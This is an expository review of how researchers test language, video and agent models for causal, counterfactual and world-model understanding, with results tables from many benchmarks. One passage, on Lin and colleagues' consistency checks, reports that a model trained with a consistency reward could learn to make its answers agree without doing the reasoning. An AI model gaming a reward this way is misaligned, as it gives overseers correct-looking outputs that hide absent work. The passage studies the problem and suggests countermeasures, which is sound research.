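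Sahasrabudhe predicts indistinguishable learning curves for matched forward and backward training runs. Papadopoulos and colleagues had already tested this by training identical models in both directions. The backward model ended with a loss 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. The forward model also had a lower loss in six other languages, and in English and French the gap grew with context length.

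*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found the same with GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience papers. The backward models predicted the text worse than the forward models at all three sizes, although they matched them on BrainBench, a neuroscience test. The differences are small, but they contradict the prediction. Both experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

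The prediction fails because Sahasrabudhe's proof reverses both the text and the direction in which the network reads it, so the changes cancel out and the task stays the same. A real backward model predicts earlier words from later ones, which is a different task, and only perfect models are certain to do equally well at both.

Training penalises a model for getting the direction of language wrong, despite the equality for perfect models. Let h be the lowest possible loss per word and A be Sahasrabudhe's measure of how much the statistics of text differ from those of reversed text. A model that gave every text the probability of its reverse would have a loss of h + A. Sahasrabudhe accepts that A is above zero for human language, so this loss is higher than the minimum.

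But training rewards predicting the order of words, which need not match the order of causes. A story can mention the fundraiser before the wine tasting that made it possible, and a model has to learn from other texts that "because of" puts the effect first.

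## Questions with changed premises put to language models

A tester can also change a rule or fact that an answer depends on and ask a language model what follows. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks that models handled well under the usual rules. In one, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 9, the number after 8 is written 10, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. In another, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares in chess. A third used an invented programming language, identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0.

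The steps for solving each task are the same under the usual and altered conditions, so a model with a general method should do about equally well under both. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

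A model might also fail because it ignored the new rule, a possibility that also makes failed mass swaps in video hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question to each task. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. A model that answers this correctly has registered the rule, so a wrong sum means it had trouble applying the rule.

Lower scores don't prove that a model has only memorised answers. People who have added in base 10 all their lives would probably make more mistakes in base 9 too, even if they understand how addition works. The results are also from 2023, and today's models are far better at arithmetic and code.

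### A program with a hidden variable

The altered tasks that Wu and colleagues call counterfactual don't require abduction, the step of inferring hidden circumstances from what happened. The base-9 question contains all the information needed to answer it. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that the question is an intervention, do(base = 9).

A short program shows the difference:

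```
def f(x, r):
    if r < 5:
        return x + r
    else:
        return x * r
```

Suppose a model can read this program and knows that r is a whole number from 1 to 9. Here are four questions about it:

| What the model learns | What it has to work out | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about r | The output of a new run with x = 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 15, 18, 21, 24 or 27 |
| A run had x = 1 and r = 7 | The output with x = 3 and the same r | 21 |
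| A run with x = 1 gave 7 | What that run would have given with x = 3 | 21 |
| A run with x = 1 gave 5 | What that run would have given with x = 3 | 7 or 15 |

The first two questions are about interventions and the last two are about counterfactuals. In the third row, the model first has to infer that r was 7. The output can't have come from 1 + 6, because the program adds only when r is below 5. Keeping r at 7 and changing x to 3 then gives 21. The second row has the same answer, but r is given, so the model doesn't need abduction.

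In the last row, r could be 4 or 5, since 1 + 4 and 1 × 5 both equal 5. A model that picked one value and ignored the other would give an incomplete answer. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly argues that unless a model has a well-calibrated estimate of the hidden circumstances, its "counterfactual" is only an ordinary prediction phrased in causal language.

### Reasoning models working backwards

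Vashishtha and colleagues generated programs of this type from templates and wrote two versions of each question, one that hides the extra variables and one that reveals them. Several hidden values often fit the observed output, so a model gets credit for an exact match only if it lists every possible answer. These are the exact-match scores on the counterfactual versions:

| Model | Short branches | Long branches | While loops | Three hidden variables |
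|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1% | 77.9% | 63.1% | 47.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 73.0% | 58.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 4.4% | 41.7% |

The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect when the questions revealed the variables. Vashishtha and colleagues report in their summary that performance dropped by 25 to 40% on the counterfactual versions. This describes the overall gap better than their statement that these models scored less than half, which their results support only for programs with three hidden variables.

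They attribute the gap mainly to failures of abduction. But working backwards from an output to an unknown value also takes more computation, and finding every valid answer is harder than finding one. In one of their programs, a loop adds up numbers and subtracts 5 on some passes, depending on an unknown value r. With x = 10 the output was 36, and the question is what it could have been with x = 8. No simple equation gives r, but trying different values shows that only r = 9 produces 36, so the answer is 23.

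Vashishtha and colleagues count this kind of trial and error as a failure of planning, and they told the language model that judged the reasoning to mark it down. But trying each value and keeping those that fit the observation is a valid, if slow, form of abduction. This weakens their finding that larger models are no better at abduction than smaller ones, because that finding is based on the judge's planning scores.

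The word problems are better evidence because the extra arithmetic is easy. In one, an office orders six catering trays at $68 each, with 14% off and an unstated service fee per tray, and pays $353.88. The trays cost $350.88 after the discount, so the fees add up to $3, or 50 cents per tray. At that rate, 11 trays would cost $648.78. GPT-4o got 93.1% of such problems right when the hidden amount was given and 68.6% when it had to be worked out.

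### Training models to infer what is hidden

Small networks can learn abduction if they train on it directly. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on lists of number pairs generated by the equation y = βx + u. The slope β is the same throughout a list, while the noise u differs from pair to pair. The model then receives the position of one pair and a new value x′, and has to predict the y that x′ would have produced with that pair's noise.

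Suppose the list shows that β is 2, and the chosen pair is x = 2 and y = 3. The noise must be 3 − 4 = −1, so with x′ = 5 the answer is 10 − 1 = 9. A single formula combines these steps:

y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

The model therefore doesn't have to represent u separately. Miller and colleagues prove that a formula of this kind exists whenever the inputs and the output together determine the noise. This condition fails in the short program, for example, where x = 1 and an output of 5 leave two possible values of r.

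The transformer's error was close to the lowest possible when the list contained enough pairs. Three recurrent networks, an older type that reads its input one step at a time, also learned the task. A transformer without attention heads learned nothing useful. Greater depth and more varied training data also reduced the error. These networks trained only on this numerical task, so the study shows that the architecture can support abduction but does not show that models learn it from ordinary text.

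Vashishtha and colleagues tried two ways of teaching it to existing language models, using only programs with short branches. In the first, small Qwen models learned to imitate the worked solutions of a stronger model. In the second, they learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. These are the results for the version with 7 billion parameters:

| Type of program | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
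|---|---|---|---|
| Short branches | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Three hidden variables | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| While loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Reinforcement learning carried over better to new kinds of program, and also to word problems, where imitation failed. But 8.1% on loops is still very low. The judge's ratings suggest that the trained models often chose the right strategy and then miscalculated.

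Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, report a much larger gain on formal causal calculations. Their questions give probabilities for a made-up population and ask, for instance, what would have happened to untreated people if they had been treated. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 93.5% after reinforcement learning, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3. On reworded questions, the two models they trained by reinforcement learning averaged 85.7%, so the gain doesn't depend only on familiar phrasing.

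However, the comparison may be unfair to o3. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, "appearance" has a 0.4358 probability of being high when traffic congestion is low, and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases of low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. The correct answer is "no", but the answer key gives "yes" because its formula subtracts the second probability from the first. A model trained on such questions learns this convention, whereas o3 had to guess it. o3 scored 30% on this kind of question, its lowest score among the seven kinds in the test.

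### Changing a premise and changing it back

Correct answers to counterfactual questions are hard to produce in large numbers. Lin and colleagues avoid needing them by having the model change a premise and then undo the change, which should bring back the original answer. Passing this check is necessary for sound causal reasoning, because a model that reliably works out the effect of every change will return to the original answer.

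A model can return to its original answer when a change is undone without having responded to the change correctly. It can do this by ignoring both changes or by consistently applying any wrong rule. In the short program with r = 7, for example, changing x from 1 to 3 and back should give 7, 21 and 7. A model that mistakenly adds r every time gives 8, 10 and 8, so it passes the test with three wrong answers.

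Lin and colleagues compared the consistency and accuracy of six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, most models were more often accurate than consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the models had memorised answers. On CruxEval, which asks about short Python functions, the models were generally more consistent than accurate, meaning they often repeated the same wrong answer.

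Failing the check doesn't always indicate bad causal reasoning, because the model has to write the changed questions itself. In failed examples from Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B, the third question didn't properly undo the change made in the second. It therefore differed from the first question, and their answers didn't need to match.

The model also writes all three answers in one response, so the first answer can influence the last. This became a problem when Lin and colleagues used consistency as a training reward. If training went on too long, a model could learn to make the two answers agree without doing the reasoning. The researchers recommend stopping training early or, in applications where this matters more, producing each answer in a separate run.

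Consistency can still help filter answers. Lin and colleagues had models retry until their first and last answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This made most models more accurate on maths problems with an added condition, but results on altered code were mixed.

### Answering "what if" without describing what happened

A video model may also learn to answer counterfactual questions by a shortcut. Cui (2025), in *CausalPool*, simulated 16,384 clips of a single ball moving on a pool table. Some multiple-choice questions ask what happened in the clip, while others ask what would have happened if, for example, the ball had started faster. Cui trained separate copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that takes video and text, on each kind:

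| Training | Counterfactual questions | Descriptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 27% | about 38% |
| Descriptive questions only | 38% | 84% |
| Counterfactual questions only | 70% | 45% |

One model scored 70% on counterfactual questions, where guessing would give 25%, but described the clips only slightly better than the untrained model. A model that infers the ball's path and then changes the ball's starting speed should be able to describe the original path. In one example, the model reported a wall collision that never happened, but correctly predicted the path the ball would take if its velocity were reversed.

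Cui concludes that the model ignores the video and works out the answers from the wording of the questions. This seems the most likely explanation, and it would mean the model passed a counterfactual test without abduction. But the model may instead extract some information about speed and direction that it hasn't learned to use in descriptions. Cui reports no test with the video removed or replaced. If the model still scored about 70% with the wrong clip, it would clearly be relying on the wording.

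### Open questions with no single answer

Most "what if" questions that people ask have no answer key. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 of these questions for the benchmark WhatIfBench. They cover science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread.

The score has two parts, both of which rely on GPT-5.4 as the judge:

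- The process score covers the causal links in the answer. The judge breaks the answer into claims, draws arrows between causes and effects, and checks whether the answer explicitly supports each arrow.
- The rubric score measures how well the answer stays with the premise and covers the important mechanisms, limits and uncertainties for that question.

GPT-5.5 had the highest average, at 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. The other four models scored between 52.0 and 56.3. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a gap in the causal chain, found in 49% of GPT-5.5's answers and 61% of Claude's. All six models scored 90% to 93% on IfQA, an older benchmark whose "what if" questions have short, fixed answers.

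Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent answers often hide weak causal reasoning. But the scores are hard to interpret, because a score of 64.6 isn't a percentage of correct answers and there are no scores for answers written by people. The process score also measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not whether those links are true, so a clear but false explanation could outscore a correct but brief one.

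Scores seem to depend on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a prompt designed for causal reasoning, its process score rose from 57.4 to 68.3 on history and society but fell from 72.8 to 64.0 on science and technology. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the scores, since it stayed the same when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge.

### How much a harmless rewording changes

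Many tests of language models have no correct new answer to check for, so they only count how often the output changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* why this count can mislead. They swapped all the gendered words in 919 medical questions where the patient's gender should make no difference. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its diagnoses.

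When Yang and colleagues reworded one sentence of each question without changing its meaning, 14.1% of the diagnoses changed. The difference between this rate and the rate after the gender swap is small enough to be chance. Every edit alters the wording as well as the intended factor, so the changes after the gender swap may reflect this model's sensitivity to wording rather than gender bias. A larger model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a small but statistically significant difference.

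A rewording used as a control must change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. In a test that asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a patient could manage at home, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. Running the same prompt again is too weak a comparison. In the medical tests, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 didn't exceed the effect of rewording. Begiristain and colleagues used repeated runs as the baseline for video, comparing each change with the effect of a new random seed.

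Yang and colleagues then re-examined three earlier studies:

| Study | Original finding | Result with a rewording baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb | Gender and writing style affect medical advice | 5 of 120 tests significant, none of them for gender |
| Q-Pain | Race affects advice on pain treatment | Rewording also had a significant effect in 4 of 5 cases where a demographic change did |
| DiscrimEval | Age, race and gender affect important decisions | 0 of 14 comparisons significant, in different models from the original |

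These results weaken the evidence for bias but don't rule it out. The repeat of MedPerturb used only 100 medical cases, so it could easily have missed small effects. Some rewordings may also have altered the meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline and make real effects harder to detect. In the DiscrimEval test, changing a person's race to Black shifted the larger model's log-odds by as much as 1.00, which multiplies the odds of a favourable decision by about 2.7. An effect that large could matter in practice even though the test couldn't separate it from the effect of rewording.

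The baseline matters less when the tester knows the correct new answer, because a model that changes its answers at random will rarely give 100 for 27 + 62 in base 9.

The direction of the changes is informative even without a correct answer. Suppose a gender swap and a rewording each change 15 answers out of 100. If all 15 changes after the swap are from "see a doctor" to "stay at home", while those after the rewording go in both directions, the swap has a real effect that the totals don't show.

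Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen models whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Switching the person from male to female changed the answer at most 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But it consistently moved the models towards "nurse", lowering the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

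## Agents tested with different actions and altered rules

A question with a changed premise states the change, but an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions and observes the results, often has to discover changes for itself. Two kinds of swap test suit agents. One is to ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the same situation under the same rules. The other is to keep the task fixed but change a rule, such as which key opens a door, and check whether the agent's predictions and behaviour adjust to the new rule.

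Records of past behaviour rarely show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, so the tester needs a simulator, a rulebook or a map to determine the answer. What-If World also contrasted two actions, but it used a vision-language model as a judge instead.

### Detours in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested transformers against the street map of Manhattan. They trained the transformers, without showing them a map, to predict the next direction in trips between pairs of intersections. Each trip was written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions.

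By the usual measure, the networks had learned the city's street layout. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the board, though. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A player who picks columns at random without looking at the board makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because a column is rarely full.

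Their own test covers moves further ahead. A taxi that goes north and then east may reach the same corner as one that goes east and then north. If both have the same destination, they should have the same onward journeys available, while taxis at different corners should have different ones. Comparing taxis at the same corner measures invariance, because how a taxi reached a corner doesn't affect where it can go next. Sensitivity is measured by comparing taxis at different corners.

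Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At random points they replaced the network's turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination, and the network had to continue from there.

| Training routes | Same corner, same futures | Different corners told apart | Legal trips, no detours | Legal trips, 10% of turns replaced | Legal trips, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
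| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The same-corner score is strict, because a network fails a pair if it accepts even one onward journey after one route but not after the other. Still, the sharp drop in performance under detours shows that the networks trained on shortest routes couldn't find their way from unfamiliar positions, though a driver with a map could.

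Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by a neural network's directions. It contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over nearby streets. Correct directions with the same rate of random errors produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain these flaws.

The featured map comes from the network trained on random walks, which also coped best with detours. Even with half of its turns replaced, 97% of its trips were legal, so a network with an incoherent map can still behave fairly robustly. Across these three networks, robustness follows the different-corner score more closely than the same-corner score, although the random walks also provided more data and far more varied positions.

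Language models that are now several generations old did poorly on the same test. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 21% for consistency.

### Orders that no player gave

The effect of an action not taken is harder to judge when other people are also making decisions. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect together under fixed rules. A game engine can therefore work out how the board would have changed if one player had given different orders.

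In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such an engine to test language models. They first replayed 33,279 recorded games in the engine, which reproduced 99.7% of them exactly. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples and prompted two larger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, without fine-tuning them.

Each model had to predict the next board in two versions of the task, one showing only one player's orders and the other showing everyone's. The larger Qwen3 model got the whole board right 65.1% of the time with everyone's orders and 20.8% of the time with one player's. GPT-6 Sol's scores were 40.5% and 7.5%, respectively.

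For the test of untaken actions, Ni and colleagues took 504 situations and two players in each. They replaced the player's real orders in four ways:

- random legal orders
- orders drawn according to how often units gave them in the training games
- the real orders with one unit's order changed
- an order for every unit to stay where it was

The model predicted the next board twice, once for the real orders and once for the replacement. The engine also produced a board for each case, keeping the other players' orders the same. Ni and colleagues compared the difference between the model's two predictions with the difference between the engine's two boards, so an error that appeared in both predictions cancelled out.

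Some replacements make no difference to the board. For example, if a German army in Munich attacks neighbouring Burgundy without support, and the French army there stays put, the attack fails and the board ends up the same as if the German army had stayed put too. A model that predicts different boards for the attack and for staying put fails on invariance, and its answer is a spurious reaction in the earlier four-cell table.

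The last two columns of the results give an F1 score for the cases where the board should change. A model scores 100% if it predicts all the right changes and no wrong ones.

| Model | Spurious reactions, own orders only | Spurious reactions, everyone's orders | Correct changes, own orders only | Correct changes, everyone's orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 51.5% | 33.1% | 44.0% | 73.0% |
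| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 59.6% | 29.4% | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 45.9% | 89.7% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol, prompted | 40.4% | 83.3% | 56.5% | 57.9% |

When the fine-tuned models received only one player's orders, they predicted a change in more than half of the cases where there was none. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the other players' hidden orders. The model has to infer those orders, and it may infer them wrongly, or infer different ones when the visible player's real orders are replaced.

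Suppose a model predicts that the French army will stay if Germany holds but leave if Germany attacks. The players write their orders at the same time, so the German order can't affect the French one. The French order is part of the background circumstances, and changing it between the two predictions breaks the same-world constraint. The model may have learned this error from the game records. If players tend to attack when a neighbour is about to leave, an attack predicts the neighbour's departure without causing it.

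The model might predict that the French army leaves in both cases. It would then correctly predict that the attack succeeds and that the board changes. Its only mistake would be its guess about France, which even an excellent player could get wrong. The score counts both errors as spurious reactions, so it overstates how often the models fail on invariance.

Revealing everyone's orders meant the fine-tuned models no longer had to guess them, and their spurious reactions fell to about 30%. This supports Ni and colleagues' explanation. The remaining spurious reactions can't come from hidden orders, so these models also make mistakes about how the orders combine.

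The explanation doesn't fit the GPT-6 models, whose rate of spurious reactions rose to between 83% and 90%. In this version they almost never missed a real change, but they also reacted to nearly everything else. Much of this may be random variation between runs. Ni and colleagues examined 17 sets of identical prompts. GPT-6 Sol gave the same answer to every prompt in only three sets and GPT-6 Luna in two, while the fine-tuned models did so in all 17.

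When GPT-6 Sol was given only one player's orders, it may have varied less because it attempted less. It got 7.5% of boards exactly right, about the same as the 7.7% for a rule that carries out that player's orders and leaves every other unit in place.

### Plans that succeed only in imagination

Wrong predictions about actions an agent has not taken matter when the agent uses them to choose what to do. Ni and colleagues had DipNet, an existing Diplomacy program, play ten phases from 500 starting positions. DipNet counted as successful if it ended with at least as many supply centres (the territories that players compete for) as it started with.

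DipNet succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played in the real engine, and appeared to succeed 82.8% of the time when it played inside a fine-tuned model that saw only DipNet's orders. When those same orders were replayed in the engine, they succeeded only 41% to 42% of the time, partly because a fixed list of orders can't adapt to what the opponents do. With everyone's orders visible, success was about 56% inside the models and about 51% on replay, so success inside the models no longer exceeded that of direct play in the engine.

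The agent drew up several sets of orders and chose the one with the best predicted result. When the other players' orders were hidden, comparing more sets raised the predicted gain but not the real gain. One would expect this when picking the highest of many unreliable estimates, because the highest is often the one that is most overestimated. When everyone's orders were visible, comparing more sets did bring real gains.

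Asking the fine-tuned models to predict the other players' orders before predicting the board barely helped. The larger Qwen3 model's exact score rose from 20.8% to 22.9%. It predicted 30.7% of the other players' orders correctly, compared with 45.9% for DipNet, which was trained on far more games.

Ni and colleagues also tested predictions of prices on Polymarket, a betting market, where no engine can compute what would have happened after a different trade. They could only compare the models' predictions with the average price movement after similar trades. When they reversed a trader's orders, the GPT-6 models predicted a price response in the expected direction 84% to 94% of the time, and the fine-tuned models about 52%. The average movement is an association, since traders may buy because they expect the price to rise, so matching it doesn't establish that a model has the causal effect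 right.

### Exploring without a goal

In these tests the rules stay the same throughout. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol called WorldTest that also covers changed rules. An agent first explores an unfamiliar environment with no goal or reward, for as long as it chooses, and can reset it to the start at any time. It then has to use what it has learned in a test. It knows the type of test in advance but not the details.

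Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and a version of the strategy game Nim. Each world has three tests:

- Prediction: the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and chooses the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- Change detection: one of the rules changes during play, and the agent has to identify when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for naming a moment before the change.
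- Planning: the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, with no resets.

Humans scored 90.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5%, the highest of the five models in the original comparison. Warrier and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall, with 44.2% on prediction, 55.8% on planning and only 19.8% on change detection. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so the gap may have narrowed.

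About 20 people attempted each problem. Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score on each one as the human figure, to exclude participants who made little effort, so the figure doesn't describe a typical person. Each model had a single attempt.

The planning score also looks less impressive when compared with random action. An agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time on average, and every time in nine of the worlds, whereas random guessing on the prediction test would score 16.7%.

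An agent can score low even when it knows the rules. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program with direct access to the true rules of each world, and it did worse than the human benchmark on all three kinds of test. For planning, it searched only ten steps ahead. So the tests measure both whether an agent knows the rules and how well it uses them.

During exploration, people reset the world in about one of every eight actions, and equally often they waited to see what would happen. Resets and waits together made up no more than 7% of any model's actions, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of their previous sequence of actions. If they then change one action, the repeat amounts to a swap test. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people reset to test hypotheses, but their data show only that people who explore this way also score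 higher than the models.

Even when a model wrote in its reasoning that the test contradicted a rule it had inferred while exploring, it often kept using the rule.

### Learning a rule and noticing that it has changed

An agent can fail after a rule changes because it didn't notice the change or because it never understood the original rule. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by running the same kind of task with and without a change. The agent handles a series of cases in a setting such as healthcare or finance and chooses one of four responses to each, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines the best response from a few facts about the case. The agent can also invent cases to see how the responses would score.

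Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One relevant fact stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third has the opposite effect from before. On the main measure, random choices score 0% and perfect choices score 100%.

The eight models averaged about 37%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 61.9%. Without the change, the average rose by only 6.2 points, so most of the shortfall comes from not learning the rule well enough. Removing the change raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 14.7 points but barely raised GPT-6 Sol's, and the weakest models had learned too little of the rule for the change to lower their scores.

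Trying more cases didn't guarantee a higher score. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried 113 different cases on average and scored 52.9%, while Gemini tried 88. Scores were more closely related to how well the models identified what had changed. When asked to describe the rule before and after the change, Gemini scored 63.7% on identifying the differences, GPT-6 Sol 47.6% and DeepSeek 44.5%. These questions were left out of the agent's later context, so they couldn't reveal the change.

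In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied more practical changes, using agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. For each task, a language model finds an assumption behind a successful solution, such as that the agent can write to a certain folder, and makes it false. The instructions and success criteria stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change.

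On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% on the original versions to 53.4% on the altered ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Success on the original tasks didn't reliably predict how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the originals (94.5% against 89.4%) but worse on the altered versions (61.9% against 74.2%).

Some of this drop occurs because the altered tasks usually need extra work, since Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original solution fail. To separate this effect from failure to identify the change, they told the agents what had changed but not how to deal with it. The agents recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, so identifying the problem was a large part of the difficulty. The agents had often seen evidence of the change, such as a failed command, without working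 out its cause, and the weaker ones tended to repeat what had failed. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar fault in a game with hidden rules, where some agents kept their early guesses after conditions had changed.

### The key that stopped working

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that forms explicit rules about its environment. Each rule states that an action has a certain effect under a certain condition. The system starts with no rules. When something unexpected happens, it proposes a rule and tests it, either by waiting for a relevant event or by running an experiment. It lets a rule guide later actions only after enough independent evidence supports the rule, and stops if counterexamples undermine it. The underlying language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, doesn't change.

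One test takes place in a simple grid world with two rooms joined by a locked door. The agent has 24 steps to find the right key, get through the door and lift a box in the far room. A red key matches the door's color but never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes, then, without warning, only the green key works for the next 20.

Each of the two main versions adds another surprise. In one, the agent can lift the box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty. In the other, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent has to put the key down before opening the door.

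The comparison system, called a frozen world model, uses the same language model to choose actions and predict their effects but learns no rules. These are the success rates over 240 episodes with layouts that Wang, Yuan and colleagues hadn't used during development:

| | Before the switch | After the switch | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen world model | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| EvoBelief | 63.3% | 75.8% | 69.6% |
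| Frozen world model, names permuted | 10.0% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| EvoBelief, names permuted | 74.2% | 87.5% | 80.8% |

In the last two rows, the researchers permuted all the colour and room names. This is a nuisance change, since a key works the same way whatever its colour is called. It rules out the possibility that EvoBelief succeeded by relying on particular names, for example through a built-in preference for blue keys and then green ones. EvoBelief could still owe its success to a design that suits this kind of puzzle, because the permuted worlds contain keys, a door and a box that behave as they did during development.

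The overall gap of 68 points is weak evidence about the effect of the switch, because the frozen model had no information about the extra conditions and almost always failed before the switch as well. A simpler version without those conditions gives a fairer comparison. In that version, the frozen model succeeded in 48.3% of episodes before the switch and 50.0% after it, while EvoBelief succeeded in 83.3% before and 78.3% after.

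In the harder versions, EvoBelief probably improved after the switch because it had already learned the rules about the door and the box. It started with no rules and had to spend early episodes finding these out. They still held after the switch, so it had to replace only the rule about the key.

In one run, the system had settled on a rule about the blue key by episode 6 and used it until episode 20. The rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and the system withdrew it. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 by experimenting, and in episode 26 an experiment confirmed that the green key opened the door.

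Removing the experiments cut success on the development layouts from 79.2% to 0.4%. Using the learned rules to plan mattered less. On a further set of layouts, the full system succeeded in 69.6% of episodes, and a version that learned rules but never acted on them succeeded in 57.1%. Its experiments often completed most of the task, for example by picking up the working key and opening the door.

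In this grid world, ordinary program code, rather than the language model, derives the rules and schedules the experiments. The language model kept predicting that the red key would open the door. EvoBelief's success is therefore evidence about the whole system, and the frozen model's failures are better evidence of what Claude Haiku 4.5 had learned about such worlds in training.

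## Reading physical variables from a model's activations

An agent's score depends on how it explores and plans as well as on what it knows, and a generated video can go wrong before a changed cause has any effect. Researchers can avoid both problems by checking whether the network's activations encode physical variables.

A network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe, like those trained to detect sentence roles, learns to predict a variable, such as a ball's speed, from those numbers while the network itself stays frozen. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, used a physics simulator to make 200 videos each of rolling balls, collisions and thrown objects, so they knew every speed and direction exactly. They ran the videos through three video diffusion models and recorded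 the activations h. Their probe is a weighted sum:

predicted value = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b were fitted on four fifths of the videos and tested on the rest. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the average.

### Why a good score needs controls

A linear probe can score high on a variable even if the network hasn't learned to compute it. For example, if a ball is at position x₁ in one frame and x₂ in the next, its velocity is x₂ − x₁. This is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe could read it directly from them.

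Speed is the size of that difference, |x₂ − x₁|, and no linear probe can read it from the positions. A ball that moves from 0 to 2 and one that moves from 2 to 0 both have speed 2. A ball resting at 1 has positions (1, 1), exactly halfway between (0, 2) and (2, 0), so any weighted sum that gives 2 for both moving balls also gives 2 for the resting one. But a layer needs only two units to compute speed. One outputs x₂ − x₁ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, the other does the same for x₁ − x₂, and their sum is the speed.

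Testers can use several controls:

- The same probe on the raw input shows what was readable before the network did anything, such as velocity in this example.
- The same probe on an untrained network shows how much comes from the architecture alone. A layer with random weights will contain units roughly like the two above, so speed may become readable without any learning.
- The same probe on the model's own output shows whether the activations hold anything that the output lacks.
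- A probe trained on shuffled labels shows whether it can score well by chance. Kneifl and colleagues got an average R² of −0.056 this way.

The input control matters most for variables that a single moment doesn't reveal. A video diffusion model works on a compressed version of the clip, called the latent, which a separate network produces. Kneifl and colleagues varied the strength of gravity between videos and tried to read it from one short slice of time. R² was 0.07 to 0.12 from the clean latent, compared with 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the model, from the activations for the same slice. The diffusion model had evidently combined information from other moments and made the result easy to read.

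### Plausibility and motion in video encoders

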